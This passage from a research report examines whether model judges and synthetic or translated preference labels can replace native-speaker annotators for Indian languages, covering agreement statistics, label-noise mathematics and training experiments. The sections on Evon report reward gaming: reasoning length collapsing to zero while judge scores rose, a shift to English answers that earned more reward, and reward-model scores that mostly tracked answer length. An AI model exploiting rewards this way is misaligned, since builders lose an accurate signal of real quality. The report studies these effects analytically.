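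Native data helped on average. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, matched people on 57.1% of pairs before training and 60.0% after training on all the varieties. After training on English pairs alone, it matched them on 56.5%. Hong and colleagues found that English preferences transferred well to other languages, but they tested on translated answers. English labels seem less useful for judging whether an answer sounds native.

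### High agreement can hide wrong choices

The trained Llama judge looks much better on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa. Alpha was 0.84 among human annotators and about 0.90 for the judge, which Whitehouse and colleagues describe as comparable. Yet the judge matched people's preferences on only 61% of pairs.

Both figures can be right. Suppose people give one answer a 5 and the other a 4, and the judge gives both a 4. The judge is off by only one point on one answer, but it has turned a preference into a tie. This apparently lowers alpha only slightly, but a builder who wants preference pairs gets no usable label. People also disagree with each other when two answers are this close, so no judge could reach 100% agreement.

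Percentage agreement can mislead as well, because when one side wins most of the comparisons, a judge can match people often just by favoring that side. In *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026), native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, compared answers from speech models with those of a baseline model. The judge, Cohere's Command A, matched the majority choice on 75.6% of pairs for one speech model and 52.4% for another, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.19 for both.

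Language-model judges can also overstate how much a model has improved. Whitehouse and colleagues used a trained judge as a reward model to tune a chat model, then had people and the Llama judge compare the tuned model with the original in ten language varieties, including Hindi in both scripts. The tuned model's average grade was 0.36 points higher than the original's when people graded, and 0.86 points higher when the Llama judge did. People preferred the original model's answer in 35% of comparisons, and the Llama judge preferred it in 10%.

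The team suspects that language-model judges give high scores to exaggerated native style. In Hindi, that might mean an answer full of references to festivals and endearments that a friend would leave out. A developer who relied only on the model's scores would think the training had worked more than twice as well as human judges found.

### Position, length and language

GPT-4 showed little bias toward the answer it read first when judging Indian-language responses, although judges often have this bias. When *PARIKSHA* repeated pairs with the answers in a different order, GPT-4 and the annotators each gave the same verdict over 90% of the time. GPT-4 also favored long answers slightly less than the annotators did. Replacing the annotators with GPT-4 would therefore not have made the labels more biased by answer order or length.

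A builder can reduce self-preference by choosing a judge that wrote neither answer, as Gnani did for Evon. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because models with similar training may write in similar ways, and the judge may give higher ratings to text that resembles its own.

A language model comparing two answers can change its verdict when their language changes, even if their meaning stays the same. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), four models judged the same answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of their verdicts changed with the language. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese, while the accuracy of the best judge, a DeepSeek model, fell only from 90.5% to 87.8%.

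These pairs had an objectively correct choice, so translation should rarely have changed which answer was better. The test did not include Indian languages, but models learn from far more Chinese text than Tamil text, so verdicts probably change at least as often in Tamil.

### Evon's judge and its benchmark score

Gnani tested its judge only on benchmarks. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that the judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, an English test of whether a judge picks the better of two answers. NVIDIA's Qwen-based judge, which is about nine times as large, scored 87.3.

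The size of the lead depends on how the scores are averaged. The 90.8 is an average over three levels of difficulty. A simple average of RM-Bench's four categories (chat, mathematics, code and safety) gives 87.5 for Gnani's judge and 87.3 for NVIDIA's. Gnani's judge did have a large and useful advantage on the hardest pairs, where the better answer has the less attractive style, with 86.4 against 77.4. In chat, the category closest to what native annotators do, it scored 76.1, slightly below NVIDIA's judge.

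A judge can also run out of space before giving a verdict. This sometimes happened when Gnani limited its judge's output to 4,096 tokens, and the judge's score on a second benchmark fell from 88.3 to 83.7 as a result. Gnani would have to allow for this before using the judge to label data in bulk.

Neither benchmark measures whether the judge agrees with Indian users, and Gnani never validated it against their preferences. The judge learned mostly from Gemini Flash's choices. If Gemini Flash tends to choose textbook Tamil, the judge has probably learned to do the same, and an English test cannot detect that.

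*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews work with model judges and lists studies that, like Gnani, never compared their judge with people.

### Synthetic preferences that start with real people

The best argument for synthetic preferences comes from *PLURAL*, because its labels are based on what people told an interviewer. Agarwal and colleagues kept only the survey questions about how people ought to live, which left 41 of 59 groups of questions. For each person and each group, a language model wrote five preference pairs about everyday dilemmas. For example, if someone said that family matters more than leisure, the model might write a question about taking a job far from one's parents.

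The team used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on the synthetic Indian pairs, and Indians on Prolific then compared the resulting model's responses with those of other models. They preferred it to the original Llama with probability 0.72. They preferred it with probability 0.62 to a model trained on about three times as many pairs from the Indian part of *Community Alignment*, where people had chosen between the responses.

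Generating data from real people's survey answers seems to work better than generating it from invented personas. Agarwal and colleagues also generated Indian data from invented personas, using the same number of examples, and measured how far each model's responses were from India's scores in a separate study of national cultures. The invented personas reduced the error by 7.0%, and the survey answers reduced it by 18.1%.

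To capture people's values, a builder might do better to survey a representative sample and have a model write the examples than to pay a narrow group of annotators for labels. A survey can reach older and rural people who would not sign up for annotation work. Each person needs only one interview, which can produce about 200 preference pairs.

However, the 0.62 does not mean that synthetic preferences are better in general. Evaluators chose the response more typical of Indian values, while *Community Alignment*'s annotators had chosen the responses they personally liked, so the question favored *PLURAL*. The team also picked the 36 prompts on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, which makes differences in values easier to see but probably makes them look larger than they would in ordinary use. In Brazil, the same comparison gave 0.52, close to a tie.

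Every prompt and response was in English, so the experiment does not test grammar, politeness or everyday wording in any Indian language. *PLURAL* could replace some native judgments about what an answer should recommend, but someone still has to judge how the answer reads.

### Which judgments and languages the evidence covers

The table lists the Indian languages in which researchers have compared model judges with native or bilingual speakers. It leaves out the speech study, which combined Hindi with seven languages from other countries.

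| Judgment | Languages | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers on health, finance and culture | Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu | GPT-4 |
| Comparing health answers | Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam | 14 models, including Sarvam-M |
| Grading single answers | Bengali, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Tamil, Telugu | Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and three others |
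| Labeling safety | The ten in the first row, Nepali, Urdu | GPT-4o |
| Recognizing refusals | Bengali, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu | Gemma 4 31B |
| Judging tone, fluency and local facts | Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi | GPT-4.1, o3 and others |

A builder can reasonably use a model to recognize refusals in Hindi, Bengali or Tamil, or to check whether an answer followed instructions. A model can also do a first pass on safety labels in all twelve languages, provided that people look for the harm it misses. The case for using a model is weakest for judging cultural facts and natural wording, which are the main reasons to hire native speakers.

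The strongest current models may judge everyday preferences much better than these results suggest, because most of the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Better knowledge of Bengali should help a judge notice grammar mistakes. It is less certain to change which of two correct answers the judge prefers, because the judges that Mukherjee and colleagues tested had preferences in common that people did not share.

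Ten scheduled languages are missing from the table: Assamese, Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri, Sanskrit, Santali and Sindhi. They had about 54 million native speakers in 2011. Sarvam AI nevertheless used Gemini 3 to compare answers in all 22 languages, in both native and Latin scripts. Hindi is the only Indian language that any of these studies cover in Latin script. Sarvam AI would have to recruit Bodo speakers to check whether Gemini's choices in Bodo are good.

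## How much does a less reliable preference signal harm the trained model?

Random labeling mistakes mostly raise the cost of training, because a developer can offset them with more labels. Systematic mistakes teach the model the wrong preference, and more labels with the same bias reinforce it. The harm from replacing native speakers therefore depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

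### Random mistakes

Suppose one answer in every Hindi pair really is better, and in 55% of pairs it is the one in everyday language. A builder wants the reward model to pick up this slight preference. If annotators mislabel a random share *e* of the pairs, the everyday answer gets the label in a share *q* of them:

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Here *p*, the true share of comparisons in which the everyday answer is better, is 55%. Annotators label that answer as better either when it is better and they are right, or when it is worse and they are wrong. With an error rate *e* of 0.25, they label it as better in 52.5% of comparisons, so their mistakes cut its lead over an even split from 5 points to 2.5.

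A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Near an even split, the margin of error with *n* labels is about 1/√*n*, so it takes about 400 labels to detect a lead of 5 points and 1,600 to detect one of 2.5. A mistake rate of *e* multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2*e*)². The table shows this factor.

| Error rate | One label per pair | Three labels per pair, keeping the majority |
|---|---|---|
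| 0% | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 18% | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 4 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 | 34 |

Taking the majority vote of three labels per pair reduces an error rate of 25% to 16%. The builder then needs 2.1 times as many pairs as with perfect labels, but 6.3 times as many labels, because each pair is labeled three times. Labeling new pairs once is more efficient, since it needs only four times as many labels.

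This result assumes that annotators make mistakes independently and equally often on every pair, that the reward model can apply what it learns from one pair to others, and that new pairs cost nothing apart from the label. The last assumption is reasonable when models write the answers to existing prompts, but it may fail when native speakers write the prompts. At an error rate of 25%, collecting three labels per pair becomes cheaper than collecting one if making a new pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a label. A builder also needs repeated labels to find careless annotators and to make a reliable test set.

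Two annotators disagree more often than either one errs, because a mistake by either can cause a disagreement. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) gives about 25% as a realistic disagreement rate, which implies an error rate of about 15% under these assumptions, a little below the 18% estimated for *PARIKSHA*. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites higher error rates for crowd workers, from 19% to 37%. At 37%, a builder would need about 15 times as many labels.

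Random mistakes also shrink the differences between the reward model's scores. If 73% of speakers prefer answer A to answer B, the true score difference is 1. With a quarter of the labels flipped, only about 62% favor A, and the difference falls to 0.47. A still scores higher, and *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that keeping answers in the right order is enough for training to improve the model. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the chat model changes less than the builder intended unless the builder lowers β to compensate.

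A builder who knows the error rate can also correct for it, since *p* = (*q* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). Robust DPO, a variant of DPO, uses a similar correction during training. But builders seldom know the error rate, and it varies from pair to pair.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Gao and colleagues measured how wrong preference labels affect the trained model. They used a large reward model to choose between pairs of English summaries and pairs of English chat answers, treated its choices as correct, and flipped a controlled share of them. They then used DPO to tune a 770-million-parameter model on these labels. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of error lowered the tuned model's win rate against the untuned one by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase in error lowered it by 20 to 30 points.

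Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the tuned model won more than half of its comparisons. With 50% wrong, tuning made the model worse. A stronger penalty on drift generally didn't help, but leaving out the least certain pairs helped with some kinds of error.

These results suggest that a builder can tolerate ordinary carelessness from annotators. Other tasks may be more sensitive to wrong labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* cites earlier work in which getting 10% of the labels wrong was enough to do significant harm, including in robot simulations.

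A builder may also miss the damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped labels in a set of 160,800 English pairs and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 points. The average score gap between better and worse answers shrank much faster, halving by 16% of labels flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. For close pairs, the formula above predicts halving at 25%.

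Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers from a chat model. When scored by the reward model trained on the original labels, the picks of the model trained with half its labels flipped were no better than random ones. But its own scores for the answers it picked kept rising as it had more to choose from, so a builder watching those scores would have seen steady progress. Those scores mostly reflected the length of the answers.

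Asking annotators to explain their choices may not catch wrong labels either. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of answers and sometimes secretly presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. In 91% of these cases, they wrote a justification without noticing the swap. An annotator who taps the wrong answer by accident may likewise give a sensible reason for it.

### Mistakes on close pairs

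Real annotation mistakes are more common on some pairs than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement, and that training a chat model with a faulty reward model tends to amplify the faults.

Wu tested whether it matters which labels are wrong by reversing those on either the clearest 30% of pairs or the closest 30%. The reward models still performed fairly well when the clear pairs were reversed, but reversing the close pairs removed nearly all of the signal. In that case, the small reward model disagreed with the version trained on unaltered labels on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when Wu reversed the same number of labels at random.

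Gao and colleagues, however, found that it made little difference whether mistakes clustered in close pairs. The results probably differ because the experiments introduced mistakes differently. In Gao's, the hardest pairs had close to a 50% chance of a wrong label, so the model learned almost nothing from them. In Wu's, every close pair had the wrong label, so those pairs consistently trained the model toward the opposite of what people preferred.

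Translation is most likely to reverse a preference when the two answers are close in quality. If a translation system makes every warm answer sound stiff, many of those reversals will be in the same direction, against the warmer answer, and their effect could be closer to the one in Wu's experiment than to the one in Gao's.

### Mistakes that lean one way

Suppose Hindi speakers prefer the everyday answer in 60% of pairs. A model judge biased toward textbook Hindi mislabels 30% of those pairs and labels all the others correctly. Only 18% of its labels are wrong, about the same as for the *PARIKSHA* annotators, but its labels favor the everyday answer in only 42% of pairs. If the same number of errors had been random, that figure would have been 56%.

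More labels do not fix this. The expected squared error of the measured share is

$$(q-p)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}$$

Only the second term, the sampling error, shrinks as *n* grows. Going from 1,000 labels to 100,000 narrows the margin of error around the builder's 42% estimate from about 3 points to 0.3, but the estimate is still 18 points too low. The extra labels therefore make the reward model more confident in the wrong prediction that Hindi speakers prefer textbook answers.

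Adding more judges doesn't help if they all share the same preferences. A sample of labels from native speakers can reveal the problem. With 400 labels, the margin of error is about 5 points, so an 18-point gap would be obvious.

Some systematic errors are fairly harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained on labels with either random noise or a systematic shift. Average accuracy on RewardBench, the English test on which M-RewardBench is based, was 84.3% without added noise and stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% with the shift. With entirely random labels, it fell to 53.2%. The stable accuracy under the shift would make sense if the shift changed how strongly an answer was preferred but seldom which answer was preferred. Random noise reduced accuracy less on safety questions than on reasoning or hard chat questions, presumably because the better answer to a safety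 question is usually clearer.

A stable score on an English test does not rule out a taste for textbook Hindi, however.

### What training against Evon's judge did

Gnani went further than most builders by using its judge, trained mainly on Gemini Flash's choices, to train an unreleased version of Evon. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers. The judge compared each answer with its neighbors in a ring, and reinforcement learning made the winning kinds of answer more likely. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* gives these changes from the version Gnani started with:

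| Test | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +13.2 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | +8.8 |
| Knowledge and reasoning in Indian languages (IndicMMLU-Pro) | +6.3 |
| Following instructions in Indian languages | +4.4 |
| Mathematics | +2.7 |
| Translation (FLORES-IN) | −17 |
| Extractive questions in Indian languages, three tests | −24 to −33 |
| Extractive questions in English (XQuAD) | −38 |

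An extractive question asks the model to copy a short answer from a passage. The trained model still included the right answer about as often, but put it in a full sentence. The F1 score used in these tests penalizes extra words, so a correct two-word answer inside a ten-word sentence scores 33 instead of 100. Many people would be happy with the sentence, so the drop in F1 probably exaggerates the harm to users.

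The translation failure is more serious. When the answer should have been in English, the share of answers in English script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The model often copied the Indian-language text instead of translating it, a result no native speaker would prefer.

The judge's score was only part of the reward. Gnani also rewarded using one script consistently, penalized repetition and tried to control the length of the model's reasoning. In one trial, it rewarded the shortest reasoning, which the judge did not receive. Average reasoning length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores improved. The script reward might likewise have encouraged the model to keep to the prompt's script, though Gnani did not test this explanation.

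Gnani reversed most of the damage by training the model on the word probabilities of its earlier version, which recovered 81% of the losses on six tests. The model kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gain in programming. But the repair lowered some scores that had been fine, including school mathematics in Indian languages, which fell by 4.8 points.

### A similar fault without preference labels

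The released Evon never trained against the judge, but its language habits changed too. The share of extractive questions in Indian languages that it answered in English rose from 8.7% before reinforcement learning to 91.7% afterwards.

The reward functions did not check which language the model answered in, and English answers earned 0.17 more reward on average. The model could still read Indian languages. When it answered in the right script, it was correct about twice as often as before, although it may have used the right script mainly on easier questions.

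Gnani also trained a separate version with a reward for using the right language, more practice at following instructions in Indian languages, and a penalty for repetition. On the extractive questions, that version's F1 score rose from 36.5 to 50.4, while the released model's fell to 17.2. Gnani changed several things at once, so the language reward may not account for all of the improvement.

Neither run shows how non-native labels affect a model. The released Evon's reinforcement learning used no preference labels, so the source of labels can't explain why it switched to English. The run with the judge used synthetic preferences, but Gnani had no second judge trained on native ones for comparison. The largest drop on extractive questions was in English, so a fault specific to Indian-language labels is an unlikely explanation. Native speakers would probably also have preferred complete sentences,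 so a judge trained on their choices could have caused much the same drop.

Gnani could isolate the effect by having native speakers label some of the same pairs and training two judges that differ only in those labels. It could then tune the same model against each judge and have other native speakers compare the results.

### Gains from English preferences

Models can improve substantially without new labels from native speakers. Yang and colleagues used a Llama 3 model's English preferences to label its own answers in other languages, then trained it on those labels in two rounds. Its average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in English and four European languages rose from 13.7% to 26.4%. Adjusted for answer length, it rose from 12.3% to 18.2%, so longer answers account for about half of the gain.

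The team also tried three ways of scoring the answers. The resulting labels matched GPT-4o's choices at different rates, so comparing the three methods shows how label quality affects training. The table covers the four European languages after one round.

| How the model scored an answer | Match with GPT-4o | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Against the English prompt | 61–69% | Gains of 3.2 to 5.5 points |
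| Against the prompt in the answer's own language | 54–57% | From almost no gain in German to 4.1 points in French |
| Against the English prompt, after translating the answer into English | 46–48% | Losses in every language |

The best labels were wrong about a third of the time by GPT-4o's standard. By the earlier formula, an error rate of 35% means a builder needs 11 times as many labels, but extra labels from a model cost little. Labels that were right less than half the time made the model worse, as the formula predicts. The table also adds evidence against translating answers, in this case into English.

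In Bengali, tuning raised the model's win rate from 4.4% to only 14.1%. This is weak evidence that its Bengali improved, because the grader was GPT-4, which had very low agreement with Bengali speakers in *PARIKSHA*, and the win rates weren't adjusted for response length.

### Translated preferences in Hindi

*Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using Continued Pre-training and Synthetic Corpus* (2024) describes how NVIDIA tuned small models for Hindi. In some runs, the company added 60,000 translated Hindi preference pairs to about 200,000 English ones. A model judge graded the answers to open-ended Hindi questions on a scale of 1 to 5.

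| Starting model | Example answers used in tuning | English pairs only | English and translated Hindi pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | English | 1.92 | 1.88 |
| Original | English and Hindi | 2.73 | 2.51 |
| Trained on more Hindi text | English | 3.81 | 4.30 |
| Trained on more Hindi text | English and Hindi | 4.28 | 4.25 |

The translated pairs helped in only one case, when the model was already good at Hindi but had not been trained on example answers in it. Translated example answers helped just as much in that case, so the pairs may have taught the model to chat in Hindi rather than what Hindi speakers prefer. Training on more Hindi text made a much larger difference than either. A builder with a weak Hindi model would probably gain more from better Hindi text than from better preference data.

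Bad translations seem to do little measurable harm on tests like these. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of a Hindi model trained on translated examples and preference pairs, with and without a filter that removed about half of them. With translations from a Llama model, the average grade on open-ended questions was 4.37 with the filter and 4.39 without it, and the fluency grade was 4.50 in both cases. On a harder test of 40 conversations, the filter raised the score with Llama's translations and lowered it with Google's, as one would expect from chance.

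The filter changed both the amount of data and its quality, so these effects may have canceled out. By the earlier formula, halving a dataset cancels the benefit of removing a 15% error rate. The filter also graded the translations and how well each response fit its prompt, but it didn't check whether Hindi speakers would choose the same answer. Models graded the fluency, so a stiff style that those models rate highly would not have lowered the score.

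Krutrim's test of its *Pragyaan* preferences is harder to interpret. A model judge compared answers in ten languages with reference answers. After DPO, Krutrim-2 beat or tied its pre-DPO version in 60.4% of cases and lost in 29.9%. In the rest, both versions scored poorly. *Pragyaan* combines wins and ties, so if more than about half of the 60.4% were ties, the tuned model lost more often than it won. Krutrim also did not train a model on other preferences for comparison.

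### A test with native speakers in Norwegian

In experiments that compare sources of preferences, native speakers seldom judge the resulting models in their own language. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader, and the Indians who judged the models in *PLURAL* did so in English.

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, asked native speakers about fluency rather than overall preference. They took a model trained on a large amount of Norwegian text and briefly fine-tuned it on example conversations in English. They then tuned one copy on machine-translated answers. Another copy wrote its own Norwegian answers, and a judge model with access to a good English answer to the same prompt graded them for qualities such as correctness, safety and brevity.

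Five Norwegians each spent 15 to 20 hours comparing the fluency of 300 pairs of answers. The model that learned from the judge beat the one trained on translations 67.5% of the time, counting ties as half. It beat the judge itself 91.8% of the time, so the judge had trained a model to write good Norwegian despite writing it poorly itself.

The team repeated the training with eight judges and used a program, checked against the Norwegians' choices, to score fluency out of 100. Five of the results show the pattern:

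| Judge | Judge's own fluency | Fluency of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.7 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2 | 93.5 |

Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model stays fluent because it learns only from its own answers. Translated text harmed fluency more than a judge with poor fluency did. Translating the 1,000 English conversations used at the start of training lowered fluency after reinforcement learning from 94.2 to 91.0.

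The model sometimes answered in English at first but switched to Norwegian within about 50 training steps, presumably because the Norwegian judges gave English answers lower grades. Evon shifted toward English under its checkable rewards, and its programs graded English answers slightly higher.

This is encouraging for builders who want to use synthetic preferences in Hindi or Tamil, which models already write fluently. It is less encouraging for Bodo or Santali, because a model that cannot write a language well has no fluent answers of its own to learn from.

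The experiment also had no group trained on native preferences, and the Norwegians judged only which answer was more fluent. A judge that always prefers textbook Tamil could train the model to write that way, and a fluency test might not detect it, because everyday and textbook Tamil can both be fluent.
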